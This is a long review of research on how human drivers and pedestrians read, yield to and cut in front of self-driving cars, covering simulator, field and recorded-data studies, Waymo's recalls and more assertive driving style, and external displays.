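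Surprise is only one way to explain the positions and speeds in the recordings, however. Rahmani and colleagues introduce required braking partly as a sign of how aggressive the *first* car is, because it measures how hard the other car has to brake for it. On that reading, the self-driving cars may have entered the junction when a human driver would have waited. Drivers impatient with a slow car ahead might also have kept their speed up until late. The recordings aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

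The two fleets also drove differently. From a standstill, Waymo's cars accelerated much as people do, quickly at first and then gently. Lyft's cars started more weakly, eased off slightly and then sped up again, which another driver could easily take for a change of mind. Human drivers' acceleration also varied more in encounters with Lyft's cars. Waymo's cars went first in 60% of their conflicts with human drivers, and Lyft's in 43%. Human drivers were more likely to go ahead of a Lyft car than a Waymo car when it had been on course to arrive first. Rahmani and colleagues treat this as taking advantage, as drivers do when they cut in on robotaxis.

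A driver who has learned to read one company's cars may therefore misread another's, and Rahmani and colleagues suggest that some standardisation could help. They also acknowledge that the recordings come from different cities, where people may drive differently anyway. Both fleets had conspicuous roof sensors, so it is hard to know whether drivers were reacting to how the cars moved or how they looked. The same problem arises with lights and labels.

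### Fifty drivers in virtual reality

Yang and colleagues tested movement separately from appearance by making every self-driving car look the same. They recruited 56 licensed drivers in New York City, six of whom dropped out because of motion sickness. The remaining 50 wore a virtual-reality headset and drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They knew they would meet self-driving cars, but not how each car would behave.

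The four junction scenarios had no traffic lights, and both approaches had yield signs. In three of them the cars came from roads at right angles, with both going straight, both turning left, or one doing each. In the fourth they came from opposite directions and both turned left. Where the right-hand rule applied, it gave priority to the participant in one group and to the self-driving car in the other. The simulated car began by matching the participant's speed, so that the two would arrive at about the same time. It then did one of three things:

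- The *contingent* car responded to what the participant did. A neural network trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers decided, again and again during the approach, whether to cross or keep slowing.
- The *always-yield* car slowed down, held a low and constant speed up to the edge of the junction, and then drove through.
- The *never-yield* car drove straight through without giving way.

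Each participant met all three in each scenario, in random order, for a total of 12 trials. After each trial they rated how hesitant, stressed and relaxed they had felt on five-point scales. Yang and colleagues analysed the 544 of the 600 trials in which participants had noticed the other car. The table shows how the ratings differed from those for the contingent car.

| | Hesitance | Stress | Relaxation |
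|---|---|---|---|
| Always-yield car | +0.39 | +0.49 | −0.55 |
| Never-yield car | −0.02 | +0.78 | −0.90 |

All of these differences except the −0.02 are statistically significant. As Yang and colleagues had predicted, the contingent car was the least stressful and most relaxing. They had also expected it to cause the least hesitation, but the never-yield car caused just as little. Hesitation also depended on who had priority and on the junction's layout, whereas the pattern for stress was similar across these conditions.

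The never-yield car was legible in the roboticists' sense, because participants could tell early what it was going to do. One said its firmness made it easy to know that they should yield. People still disliked it. Of the 34 who commented on its behaviour, 20 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless.

With the always-yield car, participants often couldn't tell what was happening. "I didn't know if I was supposed to go or not," one said. Another called the car pushy, saying that in real life drivers who inch forward are trying to hurry others along. This fits the data from Jackson, where drivers who crept forward took shorter gaps, and the British survey in which only about half of drivers read slowing without stopping as giving way.

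The always-yield car crept forward and never stopped to let anyone pass, so the trouble may have been its creeping rather than its yielding. A car that stopped well short of the junction might have caused much less hesitation, but Yang and colleagues did not test one. Their experiment is good evidence against yielding ambiguously, but weaker evidence against always yielding.

Yang and colleagues attribute the contingent car's success to behaviour that is both responsive and familiar. Participants rated it the most like real traffic, at 8.27 out of 10, compared with 7.41 for the never-yield car and 7.30 for the always-yield car. Because the contingent car was both responsive and trained on human drivers, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Familiarity alone can't explain the result, because some people found the never-yield car both familiar and unpleasant. One participant gave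 it full marks for familiarity and the worst ratings for hesitance, stress and relaxation, and said it was just like drivers in a rush.

A simulator lets researchers stage the same close encounter hundreds of times, which would be dangerous on a street, and change only the other car's behaviour, so the differences in the table can be attributed to how the cars drove. But nobody in a headset risks injury or a repair bill, and this may change how long they wait or how boldly they go. The simulated car also handled differently from a real one, and because it timed its arrival to match the participant's, people had to negotiate far more often than on an ordinary trip. The ratings record how hesitant people felt. Yang and colleagues also recorded pedal use and vehicle motion, but left those data for a later paper. The participants were mostly young New Yorkers, and Yang and colleagues expect the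 same contingent car to do less well where people drive differently.

One participant described a comparable experience on real roads. At hilly junctions in San Francisco, this driver usually tried to let the other car go first. When that car was a Waymo, the two cars would sit facing each other for up to 30 seconds. Gestures and eye contact didn't help, so the driver usually ended up going first.

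### Struck from behind

The driver behind a self-driving car also has to predict what it will do, often with only a second or two to react. In 2019, companies testing self-driving cars in California reported 105 crashes over 2.85 million miles, or about one every 27,000 miles. Most were minor, and in most cases a human driver had hit the test car from behind or sideswiped it. Peng and colleagues compare this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, but many minor crashes are never reported to the police, so the human figure leaves out many crashes of the kind the companies reported.

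Those were prototypes, and their record doesn't show how often people run into the back of a robotaxi in 2026. Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. But rear-end collisions at junctions are mostly slow and seldom serious, so a fleet could have an excellent record on serious crashes and still be hit from behind unusually often. A fair comparison would count collisions from behind per mile, on the same kinds of street, with the same threshold for reporting them.

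Even a reliable crash rate would not explain why the crashes happen. The law generally expects drivers to keep far enough back to stop in time, so the driver behind usually takes the blame. But a driver who is legally at fault may still have been surprised by something few human drivers would do. Peng and colleagues argue that the test cars in the 2019 crashes did not appear to be at fault, but that some may have been too cautious and behaved too differently from what other drivers expected.

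An explanation based on surprise also has to account for exposure, meaning how often a car is in a position to be hit. Suppose a human driver brakes with another car close behind 1,000 times a month, and a self-driving car does so 2,000 times because it stops for more things. If one in 100,000 of these stops leads to a collision for either car, people will hit the self-driving car twice as often, even though its stops are no more surprising. Surprise would instead raise the number of collisions *per stop*, especially at stops a human driver would not have made.

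Rahmani and colleagues cite analyses of Californian crash reports that identified unexpected behaviour by self-driving cars as a main factor in their collisions, many of which happened at or near junctions. This supports surprise as an explanation, but crash reports cover only the stops that ended in a collision. Estimating how much surprise adds to the risk would also require counting similar stops that did not.

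### Cars that misread people

Self-driving cars also misread human signals. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the company's whole fleet of 4,488 robotaxis. One concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it, in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

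Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Human drivers understand that a raised hand holds them back until the officer waves them on, even if a lorry passes in between. An earlier recall involved a similar mistake. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo updated the whole fleet, but most of the reported cases of cars passing stopped buses happened after the update, so in November 2026 the regulator began looking into whether it had worked.

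The other November recall concerns Waymo cars driving into closed freeway lanes, which happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November. According to the recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the company changed its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed off with cones. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of the danger to construction workers, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. In late November it was still working on a permanent remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) had already covered Waymo cars driving at speed through freeway construction zones.

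A car that drives past cones has failed to recognise or respect a standard, fixed marking. A rolling roadblock, in which a police car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind it, takes more interpretation. When a Waymo car met one in California, it tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder, until police blocked its way. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls that his first rolling roadblock confused him, but he stayed back because he reasoned that the officer probably didn't want him to pass.

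Hogan knew no rule or precedent for the situation, but he could guess what the officer wanted. Teaching a car simply to obey hand signals would not enable it to make such guesses. As he also mentions, someone who isn't a police officer might then wave the car through a red light.

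## Drivers who cut in on robotaxis

People can stop a car whenever they like if they know it will always obey a raised hand, and they can pull out in front of it if they know it will always brake. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze what happens when pedestrians meet cars that reliably stop.

### Chicken at the crossing

Millard-Ball treats a pedestrian and an approaching car as players in a game of Chicken. Each would rather the other gave way, and both do worst if neither does. A pedestrian facing a human driver has a reason to hold back, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. When Millard-Ball replaced the human driver in the game with a self-driving car, the pedestrian stepped out and the car gave way. He explained in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change* that the pedestrian knows the car won't be drunk or distracted and will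 follow the law.

He thought this could make cities better places to walk. But in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* he also described how planners might keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and punishing jaywalkers. A release from UC Santa Cruz, where he was a professor, mentions a third possibility, that fewer people will want self-driving cars because everyone else slows them down. All of this assumes that people can tell which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out.

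Drivers face much the same choice when they think about pushing in front of another car. Suppose that pushing in saves a driver 5 seconds, and that a crash would be as bad for them as losing 1,000 seconds. If the other car yields with probability p, and waiting gains nothing, pushing in pays only when

5p − 1,000(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1,000 ÷ 1,005, or about 0.995

Drivers who push in on a human driver who yields 99 times in 100 lose about 5 seconds on average, so even someone that polite refuses often enough to deter them. A robotaxi that yields 9,999 times in 10,000 does not deter anyone, because drivers who push in on it gain 4.9 seconds on average.

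These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how many seconds a crash counts as. The 1,000 seconds used here is less than 17 minutes, which seems low even for a scraped door. If a crash counts as 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day, the threshold rises to 0.99995 and the same robotaxi becomes a deterrent again. By this reasoning, drivers should take advantage of robotaxis before pedestrians do, because drivers have far less to lose in a collision.

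The calculation also shows why a company can't simply restore the deterrent. If a crash counts as a loss of 1,000 seconds, the company's cars would have to hit about one in every 200 drivers who cut in.

In real traffic, drivers also decide how closely to cut in. A shorter gap leaves the car behind less time to brake, so a driver who trusts its braking more can take a shorter gap and feel just as safe. If Millard-Ball's reasoning holds on the road, drivers should cut in more closely in front of robotaxis than in front of human drivers.

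### Cut-ins in Waymo's recordings

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) looked for this in Waymo's public driving data. Each recording lasts 9.1 seconds and tracks a Waymo car and the vehicles around it. The researchers searched about 26,000 recordings from highways and main roads for human drivers changing lanes in front of another vehicle. They measured the gap between the entering car's rear bumper and the front bumper of the car behind when the entering car crossed into the lane.

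| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, car behind at 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the entering car | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Each recording has one Waymo car and may have many human drivers, so the counts in the first row don't show that drivers cut in on robotaxis less often.

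The difference between the median gaps is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation within each group. If you picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the one in front of the Waymo car would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, the difference at matched speeds is an eighth of a second.

Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car than in front of human drivers, although they should be more common if drivers take more risks when cutting in on a robotaxi. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the car's reliable braking leaves fewer such gaps. The mix of roads may be a simpler explanation. More of the cut-ins on human drivers happened in slow city traffic, where people can squeeze into a very short space without much danger. Matching the speeds removes only part of this problem, because a car doing 50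 km/h could be on an open city street or a congested highway. The matched comparison also uses just 291 of the 706 cut-ins on the Waymo car.

Some of the paper's measurements are inconsistent. It gives a median smallest distance between the two cars during a lane change of 12.10 metres for the Waymo car and 13.21 metres for human drivers. Both are well above the median gaps at entry, but the smallest distance during a lane change can't be larger than the distance at any moment within it. Measuring between the centres of the cars would add about a car's length and could explain most of the discrepancy, but the paper defines both distances as bumper to bumper. The median lane change also lasted only 0.6 seconds, barely above the detection software's 0.5-second minimum, so the software may often have detected only part of the manoeuvre.

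The paper also contradicts itself about which car was faster. The median speed difference was 6.90 km/h for cut-ins on the Waymo car and 3.83 km/h for cut-ins on human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the larger figure as drivers closing in on the robotaxi and expecting it to make room. By their own definition, however, a positive difference means that the entering car was faster, so at 6.90 km/h it would have pulled away and restored the missing 2 metres in about a second. Elsewhere they write that the Waymo car was at least as fast as the entering car in 91.4% of cases. The contradiction matters because a short gap is much more dangerous if the car behind is catching up.

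It is also unclear whether the drivers in the recordings knew that a computer was driving the other car. Alhuraish and colleagues give no recording dates and don't say whether anyone was sitting behind the wheel. They cite a 2021 publication for the dataset, and many of Waymo's cars still carried a safety driver that year. Someone who saw a person in the driver's seat might not have realised that the car was driving itself.

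### Exploitation or a fair estimate of the risk

If the shorter gaps are real, Alhuraish and colleagues see two possible reasons. Drivers may be deliberately exploiting the robotaxi because they know it won't speed up to shut them out. Or they may have learned, perhaps without noticing, that it brakes smoothly and reliably. In that case they are estimating the risk correctly, and cutting in 7.5 metres in front of a Waymo car may be no more dangerous than cutting in 9.5 metres in front of a human driver who might be looking at a phone.

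In the Chicken calculation, both kinds of driver have raised their estimate of p, and both are right to. They differ in whether they would feel entitled to the space if a person were driving the car behind them, which can't be determined from recordings of positions and speeds. Either way, the effect on the robotaxi is the same, and it is slight for a single cut-in. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo car slowed by a median of 2.42 km/h, compared with 1.42 km/h for human drivers.

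Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that robotaxis keep at least 2 metres more room beside an occupied lane. This would make each cut-in safer, but the larger gap would also make cutting in more tempting for the next driver. They raise the possibility of varying the car's behaviour slightly so that drivers can't count on it, but this would make the car harder to read.

### Tests with drivers who had been told

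Drivers in a Dutch field test believed they knew whether an approaching car was self-driving. For *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), Soni, Reddy and colleagues had 18 men wait in their own cars beside a quiet road while a Toyota Prius approached at 40 km/h. On some runs the Prius looked like an ordinary car, and on others it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a sticker reading "Self-driving". The same professional driver drove it every time, but on the "self-driving" runs he held the wheel low down so that his hands were less visible. For safety, the participants did not pull out. Instead, each held up a hand and lowered it at the last moment when he would still have done so.

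Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the "self-driving" car. Soni and colleagues told about half of them, before their last three encounters with the car, that it drove very safely and could predict what others would do. In this group, the average critical gap for the car fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds. These men also left less room when they moved back in after overtaking, 1.3 seconds compared with 1.7 in the runs without any information. The other participants read that the car might fail to detect its surroundings, and their critical gap hardly changed, going from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds. But the two groups' critical gaps didn't differ significantly at either stage, so the evidence that favorable information about the car makes drivers bolder is weaker than the fall in the first group suggests.

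The participants said the warning had not worried them because they could see a driver in the car and assumed he would take over if something went wrong. Some of their boldness may therefore have come from trust in the driver, which a car with an empty driver's seat would not inspire.

Soni and colleagues found no difference in how closely the men followed the car. They think this is because a driver who cuts in relies on the car behind to keep a safe distance, while a driver who follows has to keep it himself. This fits the idea that people take advantage of the machine's caution, since the men changed their behaviour only where that caution could help them. However, the test may have missed a difference, because the satellite positioning had an error of about 4 metres and the Prius kept to a nearly constant speed.

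Soni and colleagues list three small field tests, with nine or ten drivers each, in which at least some people followed self-driving cars more closely than ordinary ones. In the Chinese test, drivers who believed in the technology kept closer and sceptics stayed further back. Simulator studies have also found that people leave less room when they drive near a line of automated vehicles. Reports conflict on whether people drive more smoothly behind a self-driving car, even when they describe the same experiment. Soni and colleagues report smoother driving in a 2019 American test, but Alhuraish and colleagues cite that test as evidence of more variable speeds. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, another simulator study, more than 90% of participants changed how they drove, but in different ways, so the size of any general effect remains unclear.

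Following a robotaxi closely is weaker evidence that a driver is exploiting it than cutting in front of it. The driver behind doesn't benefit from the robotaxi yielding, and relies on it not to brake suddenly, which the crash reports from California suggest is risky.

### Aggressive and defensive drivers

Ma and Zhang, in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, asked whether some drivers are more inclined than others to take advantage of automated vehicles. They used a questionnaire to sort 36 people into equal groups of aggressive, moderate and defensive drivers. Because of the pandemic, participants watched recordings from a driving simulator online and reported what they would do, instead of driving in the simulator themselves.

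In the first set of scenes, participants followed either a human-driven car or a self-driving one that behaved more cautiously, for example by waiting three seconds after a traffic light turned green. Ma and Zhang then showed them four new situations and paused each video before it was clear what the other car would do. In one, participants had to decide whether to turn left across the path of an oncoming car about seven seconds away.

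For aggressive drivers, the odds of choosing the pushier option were 2.64 times as high when the other car was self-driving, a result that only just reached statistical significance. The difference was not significant for moderate drivers, defensive drivers, or the 36 participants as a whole. The direct test of whether the three groups reacted differently was not significant either, so the study does not establish that only aggressive drivers exploit self-driving cars. With 12 people in each group, it could easily have missed a smaller effect in the other two.

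Drivers reacted more strongly in the first set of scenes. Aggressive and moderate drivers were much more likely to want to overtake, honk or change lanes when they were behind the self-driving car, and they felt more anxious and less comfortable. They may have been impatient with a slow car, since the two cars behaved differently in these scenes. Some aggressive drivers found a very cautious car hard to predict as well as easy to take advantage of. Four of them described self-driving cars as less predictable, and one of the four mentioned stopping at a green light.

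Being in a hurry seems to matter too. Ma and Zhang cite a German simulator experiment in which drivers were more willing to pull out in front of self-driving cars than human-driven ones, but only under time pressure. In a game of Chicken, a driver who is late values the saved seconds more and so will pull out with less confidence that the other car will yield.

### Queues and passengers

The time saved by cutting in also depends on the traffic. *Modeling Autonomous Vehicle-Targeted Aggressive Merging Behaviors in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Bae, Hunter and colleagues, 2023) simulates a freeway exit with a separate lane for exiting vehicles. Some human drivers stay in the faster lane beside it, pass as many vehicles as they can, and then force their way in front of the furthest self-driving car within reach. In heavy traffic, these drivers had significantly shorter journeys than everyone else.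 In light traffic, they saved no measurable time because there was no queue to skip.

Bae and colleagues assumed this behaviour and made it as extreme as they could, so their results aren't evidence that people drive this way. In their simulation, the queue-jumpers gained time by delaying other human drivers as well as the self-driving cars, because anyone waiting behind a robotaxi also has to wait for whoever cuts in front of it.

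Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities. One had taken a single ride in Wuhan with Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. She said that drivers in Wuhan don't necessarily yield, and that because the robotaxi follows the rules more strictly, it "ends up braking hard all the time" when they overtake or change lanes. A passenger in Guangzhou said that other cars "dare to cut in front of it" and that nobody in a hurry would choose one.

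A third passenger, from Chongqing, attributed the cut-ins to robotaxis being slow to start. He said human drivers get ready to move when the brake lights ahead go off, whereas a robotaxi waits until the car in front is already moving. Another driver may take the space before the robotaxi moves. That driver needn't be counting on the robotaxi to react in a certain way, or even know that it is a robotaxi, since an open space in a queue is enough reason to cut in.

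Some passengers valued the same restraint. The man from Guangzhou also complained of human drivers who start arguing or competing when someone cuts in, and he found the robotaxi more rational. All 18 passengers were under 30, and how often drivers cut in, or whether they do it less to human taxi drivers, can't be determined from their recollections. Their accounts suggest that reliable yielding can lead to hard braking and longer trips, even without a collision.

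### Trapping the passenger

People who mean harm can exploit the same weakness. Anyone who stands in front of a robotaxi can hold it and its passengers in place. A human driver might edge forward, reverse away or seem frightened enough to do something rash, and a harasser has to take that into account. With a robotaxi, the harasser can be as confident as Millard-Ball's pedestrian that the car won't move, and has more to gain than the few seconds the pedestrian saves. More assertive driving wouldn't solve this, because no company could let a car push a person out of the way.

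The passenger may not have many options. During one of Deng and He's test rides, the car became abnormally slow and the researcher inside panicked. There was no clearly visible emergency button, but the researcher eventually found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote operator stopped the car. The researcher wanted the car to stop, but a passenger with hostile people around the car needs it to leave. Still, the absence of a driver can make some passengers feel safer, such as a woman Deng and He interviewed who had been in arguments with taxi drivers late at night.

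### Waymo's more assertive cars

Bindley (2025) recalls in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo's cars used to be the most polite on the road in San Francisco. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it waited. By late 2025, residents had noticed a change, which the company confirmed. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which he called necessary for expanding the service in such a busy city. He also said that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive. In an extreme case in China, one of Deng and He's passengers saw two robotaxis meet at a turn and stand facing each other for ten or twenty minutes.

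Waymo also defends the change as a way to make its cars blend in and be more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. The change plausibly makes them more predictable at a stop sign, where other drivers expect a car to go when its turn comes.

Assertive driving can't restore the deterrent in the Chicken calculation, since the cars still have to brake for anyone who pushes in, but it can give people fewer chances to do so. A car that closes up the space ahead leaves less room to cut in, and once it has visibly entered a junction, the other driver does best to wait. Bindley gives no figures on whether drivers now cut in less often. Recordings from before and after the change could help to show why drivers were cutting in. If they were exploiting the cars' tendency to give way, they should have become more cautious as the cars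 yielded less, whereas if they simply trusted the brakes, the gaps they accept should have changed little.

Some passengers like how Waymo's cars now drive. One woman who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in them used to avoid them for trips downtown, and had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they get around at least as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes startle her by passing close to other cars.

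People outside the cars have had more mixed experiences. A driver who watched two Waymos zigzag between lanes in a tunnel compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver. Bindley reports that a Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. A man on a crosswalk was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing.

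These pedestrians expected Waymos to wait because they had done so before. A software update can change how a whole fleet drives without changing how the cars look. One of Deng and He's passengers in southern China expected robotaxis to be "relatively conservative and well-behaved", and was shocked when his cut in on another car. Waymo's new style is also inconsistent. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (May 2026), a reader still describes cars that freeze or overreact at minor obstacles. People now have to allow for both assertive and hesitant driving from the same car.

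Driving more like a local can also mean breaking the law. Ludwick defended this with the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. The law forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic. Human drivers customarily resolve this conflict by crossing the line to go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

Other cases are harder to defend. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. No rules conflicted in this case, though the car may have failed to recognise the sign rather than copied a bad habit. Ludwick would not comment on individual incidents. One resident had heard from a friend about a Waymo that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping. The company says its cars are designed to stop completely. She makes rolling stops herself, but only when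 she thinks it is safe, and she doubts that the car can judge this as well as she can. Copying informal habits is difficult partly because it also requires knowing when not to follow them.

It isn't clear how the change has affected safety. When Bindley wrote, the company reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers did, but that figure covers driving in both styles and leaves out startled pedestrians and minor violations.

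A driving behaviour in Waymo's software can appear wherever its cars go, so it can affect more intersections than one driver's rolling stop. The San Bruno officers had no driver to ticket, and California law did not let them cite the car. An operator apologised to them through the car's speaker. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* reported that a state law due to take effect in July 2026 would allow operating companies to be held liable for their cars' traffic violations.

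## Cars marked as driverless

The drivers who cut in on Waymo's cars may or may not have known that a computer was driving. To test whether this knowledge matters, researchers need self-driving cars that always behave the same way but are recognisable only some of the time. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, in *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections*, made this comparison in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

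### Yellow cars in a simulator

Participants drove along a motorway and a regional road, then came to three T-junctions where they had to stop and wait for a gap in the main road's traffic. In most of the drives, half of the other vehicles were self-driving. Sometimes these cars were yellow, which participants knew meant self-driving, and sometimes they looked like the other cars. Nobody told the participants how the self-driving cars would behave.

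One group of participants met defensive self-driving cars, another met aggressive ones, and a third met a mixture. In a follow-up, *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025) report that the defensive cars kept 3.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front and the aggressive ones 1.5 seconds. The simulated human drivers kept between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, so even the aggressive cars followed no more closely than the most cautious of these drivers. The follow-up calls the aggressive cars "less defensive" instead.

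At the junctions, the gaps between vehicles on the main road varied at random between 3 and 10 seconds, whoever was driving. The driving style could therefore affect participants' choices there only through what they had seen earlier in the drive.

Of the 114 participants, 95 completed the drives properly, and together they accepted 948 gaps. The table shows the average critical gap, which was 6.43 seconds in traffic with only human drivers.

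| | Defensive cars | Aggressive cars | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable, pulling out in front of a self-driving car | 6.15 | 6.86 | 6.32 |
| Recognisable, pulling out in front of a human driver | 6.66 | 6.69 | 6.76 |
| Not recognisable | 6.53 | 6.31 | 6.48 |

Aggressive self-driving cars made participants more careful if they could recognise the cars, and bolder if they couldn't. Those who could recognise them seem to have learned how the cars drove and allowed for it. The others had been driving in traffic with shorter gaps, and may have come to see those gaps as normal.

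The evidence for the first half of this result is much stronger than for the second. In front of recognisable cars, the difference between the aggressive and defensive groups was well beyond the threshold for statistical significance. For unrecognisable cars, the difference barely passed it, with a test statistic of 0.131 against a threshold of 0.130. This was one of 12 comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

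The table also contains a possible sign of exploitation. Participants in the defensive group accepted gaps about half a second shorter in front of a yellow car than in front of a human driver. But when Reddy and colleagues modelled the same choices for the follow-up, the best model for this group included only the size of the gap, not the colour of the car behind it.

Colour alone seems to have mattered little. When the yellow cars drove like the human drivers, the average critical gap was 6.33 seconds, close to that for all-human traffic. In the earlier Dutch field test, however, men accepted shorter gaps in front of a car marked as self-driving. A mark lets people apply their beliefs about self-driving cars to particular cars, so its effect depends on what they have heard or experienced.

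### Delays on the side road

The follow-up put these choices into a computer simulation of a single T-junction, with 600 vehicles an hour on the main road and 200 on the side road. All the side-road drivers were human, while the share of self-driving cars on the main road ranged from none to three quarters.

Making the less defensive self-driving cars recognisable increased the median delay on the side road by 66% to 82%. When three quarters of the main-road traffic was self-driving, the increase was 75 seconds per side-road vehicle. Fewer people pulled out in front of the self-driving cars, but this saved each car less than a second. Human drivers on the main road lost up to about 0.8 seconds, probably because side-road drivers pulled out in front of them instead.

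The more defensive cars caused 38% less delay than the recognisable, less defensive ones when they made up a quarter of the traffic, but 26% more when they made up three quarters. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the more defensive cars' long following distances spread the traffic out. A gap of 3.5 seconds is too short for most drivers to pull into, so a steady stream of cars spaced that way can block a side road that bunched traffic would occasionally leave open.

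These delays are less certain than they look. The model behind them includes people's reluctance to pull out in front of a car they recognise as driverless, but that effect was significant only at the 90% confidence level, not the usual 95%. The simulated drivers also kept the same habits however long they waited.

### A car that looked empty

Pedestrians are often close enough to a car to look for the driver's face, and the US Department of Transportation advises them to make eye contact before crossing. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when pedestrians can't see a driver. They hid the driver in a car-seat costume with a see-through panel for his eyes. He steered with the bottom of the wheel to keep his hands out of sight. The car had fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

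The researchers filmed 67 people meeting the car on Stanford's campus, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle used by many cyclists. Of the 30 they interviewed, 24 had noticed there was no driver and 26 believed the car was driving itself.

Most people crossed as usual. Only two clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and sometimes started to move again just as someone was about to cross. Those two looked for a driver before walking around the car. Other people hesitated or slowed down when the car moved again, but nearly all were forgiving. One said, "if it were a person I'd have a really negative reaction".

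Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that designers may not need a robotic face or special lights to replace the driver's gaze. Pedestrians already manage without it at night, when they can't see into cars. However, the study didn't test the same car with a visible driver, and it took place at a Silicon Valley university, where many people would have been curious about the technology. A later Dutch study with 130 participants, *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), found that pedestrians did change their behaviour when they met a car with a hidden driver.

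### Marker lamps and displays

Car designers have proposed two kinds of signal to make up for the missing driver. A marker lamp shows only that the car is driving itself. It is usually a steady turquoise light, which the engineering body SAE International recommends in *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp*, first issued in 2019. An external display shows what the car is doing or about to do, using words, symbols, moving lights or a picture of a face.

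*On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested three displays at the University of Nottingham on a car with a hidden driver. The first had a pair of eyes that looked from side to side, and when the car gave way it added a smile and the words "I'm giving way". The second showed a car symbol and "Giving way". The third had only a strip of lights, which scanned back and forth and then blinked on the side where someone was waiting. The other two also had the strip. For comparison, the car also drove the route with no display.

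The researchers analysed video of 520 pedestrians at four crossings. With or without a display, more than 80% crossed at a steady pace, and only four people crossed behind the car. Many looked at the car, and some waved, apparently to thank the driver.

A survey of 64 people helps explain why the displays had so little effect. Of the 43 who had been waiting to cross, 17 noticed the display before deciding whether to cross, and 10 said it had influenced them. When the researchers asked what information mattered most in that decision, about 80% of the answers concerned the car's speed, distance or position, and 16% named the display. But when asked what they would expect a future self-driving car to communicate, most people mentioned signals such as gestures, lights or sounds.

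People also understood some displays much better than others. Fifteen of the 18 people who rated the light strip on its own found it unclear, while most of those who saw the face or the car symbol found the message clear. Marker lamps could have the same problem, because people have to learn what a plain coloured light means.

Large and colleagues take their results as support for displays. The survey shows that people like displays, but the video gives little reason to think displays help people cross when the car is already clearly slowing. The car drove cautiously and gave way to everyone, so the study could not show whether a display would help when the car's movement was ambiguous.

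The study also couldn't show whether people would trust a display too much, because "giving way" always appeared on a car that really was giving way. A researcher in the back seat watched the pedestrians and chose each message. One person said they had "quickly" realised that the display was helping them to cross. Someone who learns this may watch the screen more and the car's speed less, and then step out when the message is wrong or meant for someone else. Slowing down is harder to misuse as a signal because it also makes the car less dangerous, while a screen can show a message at any speed.

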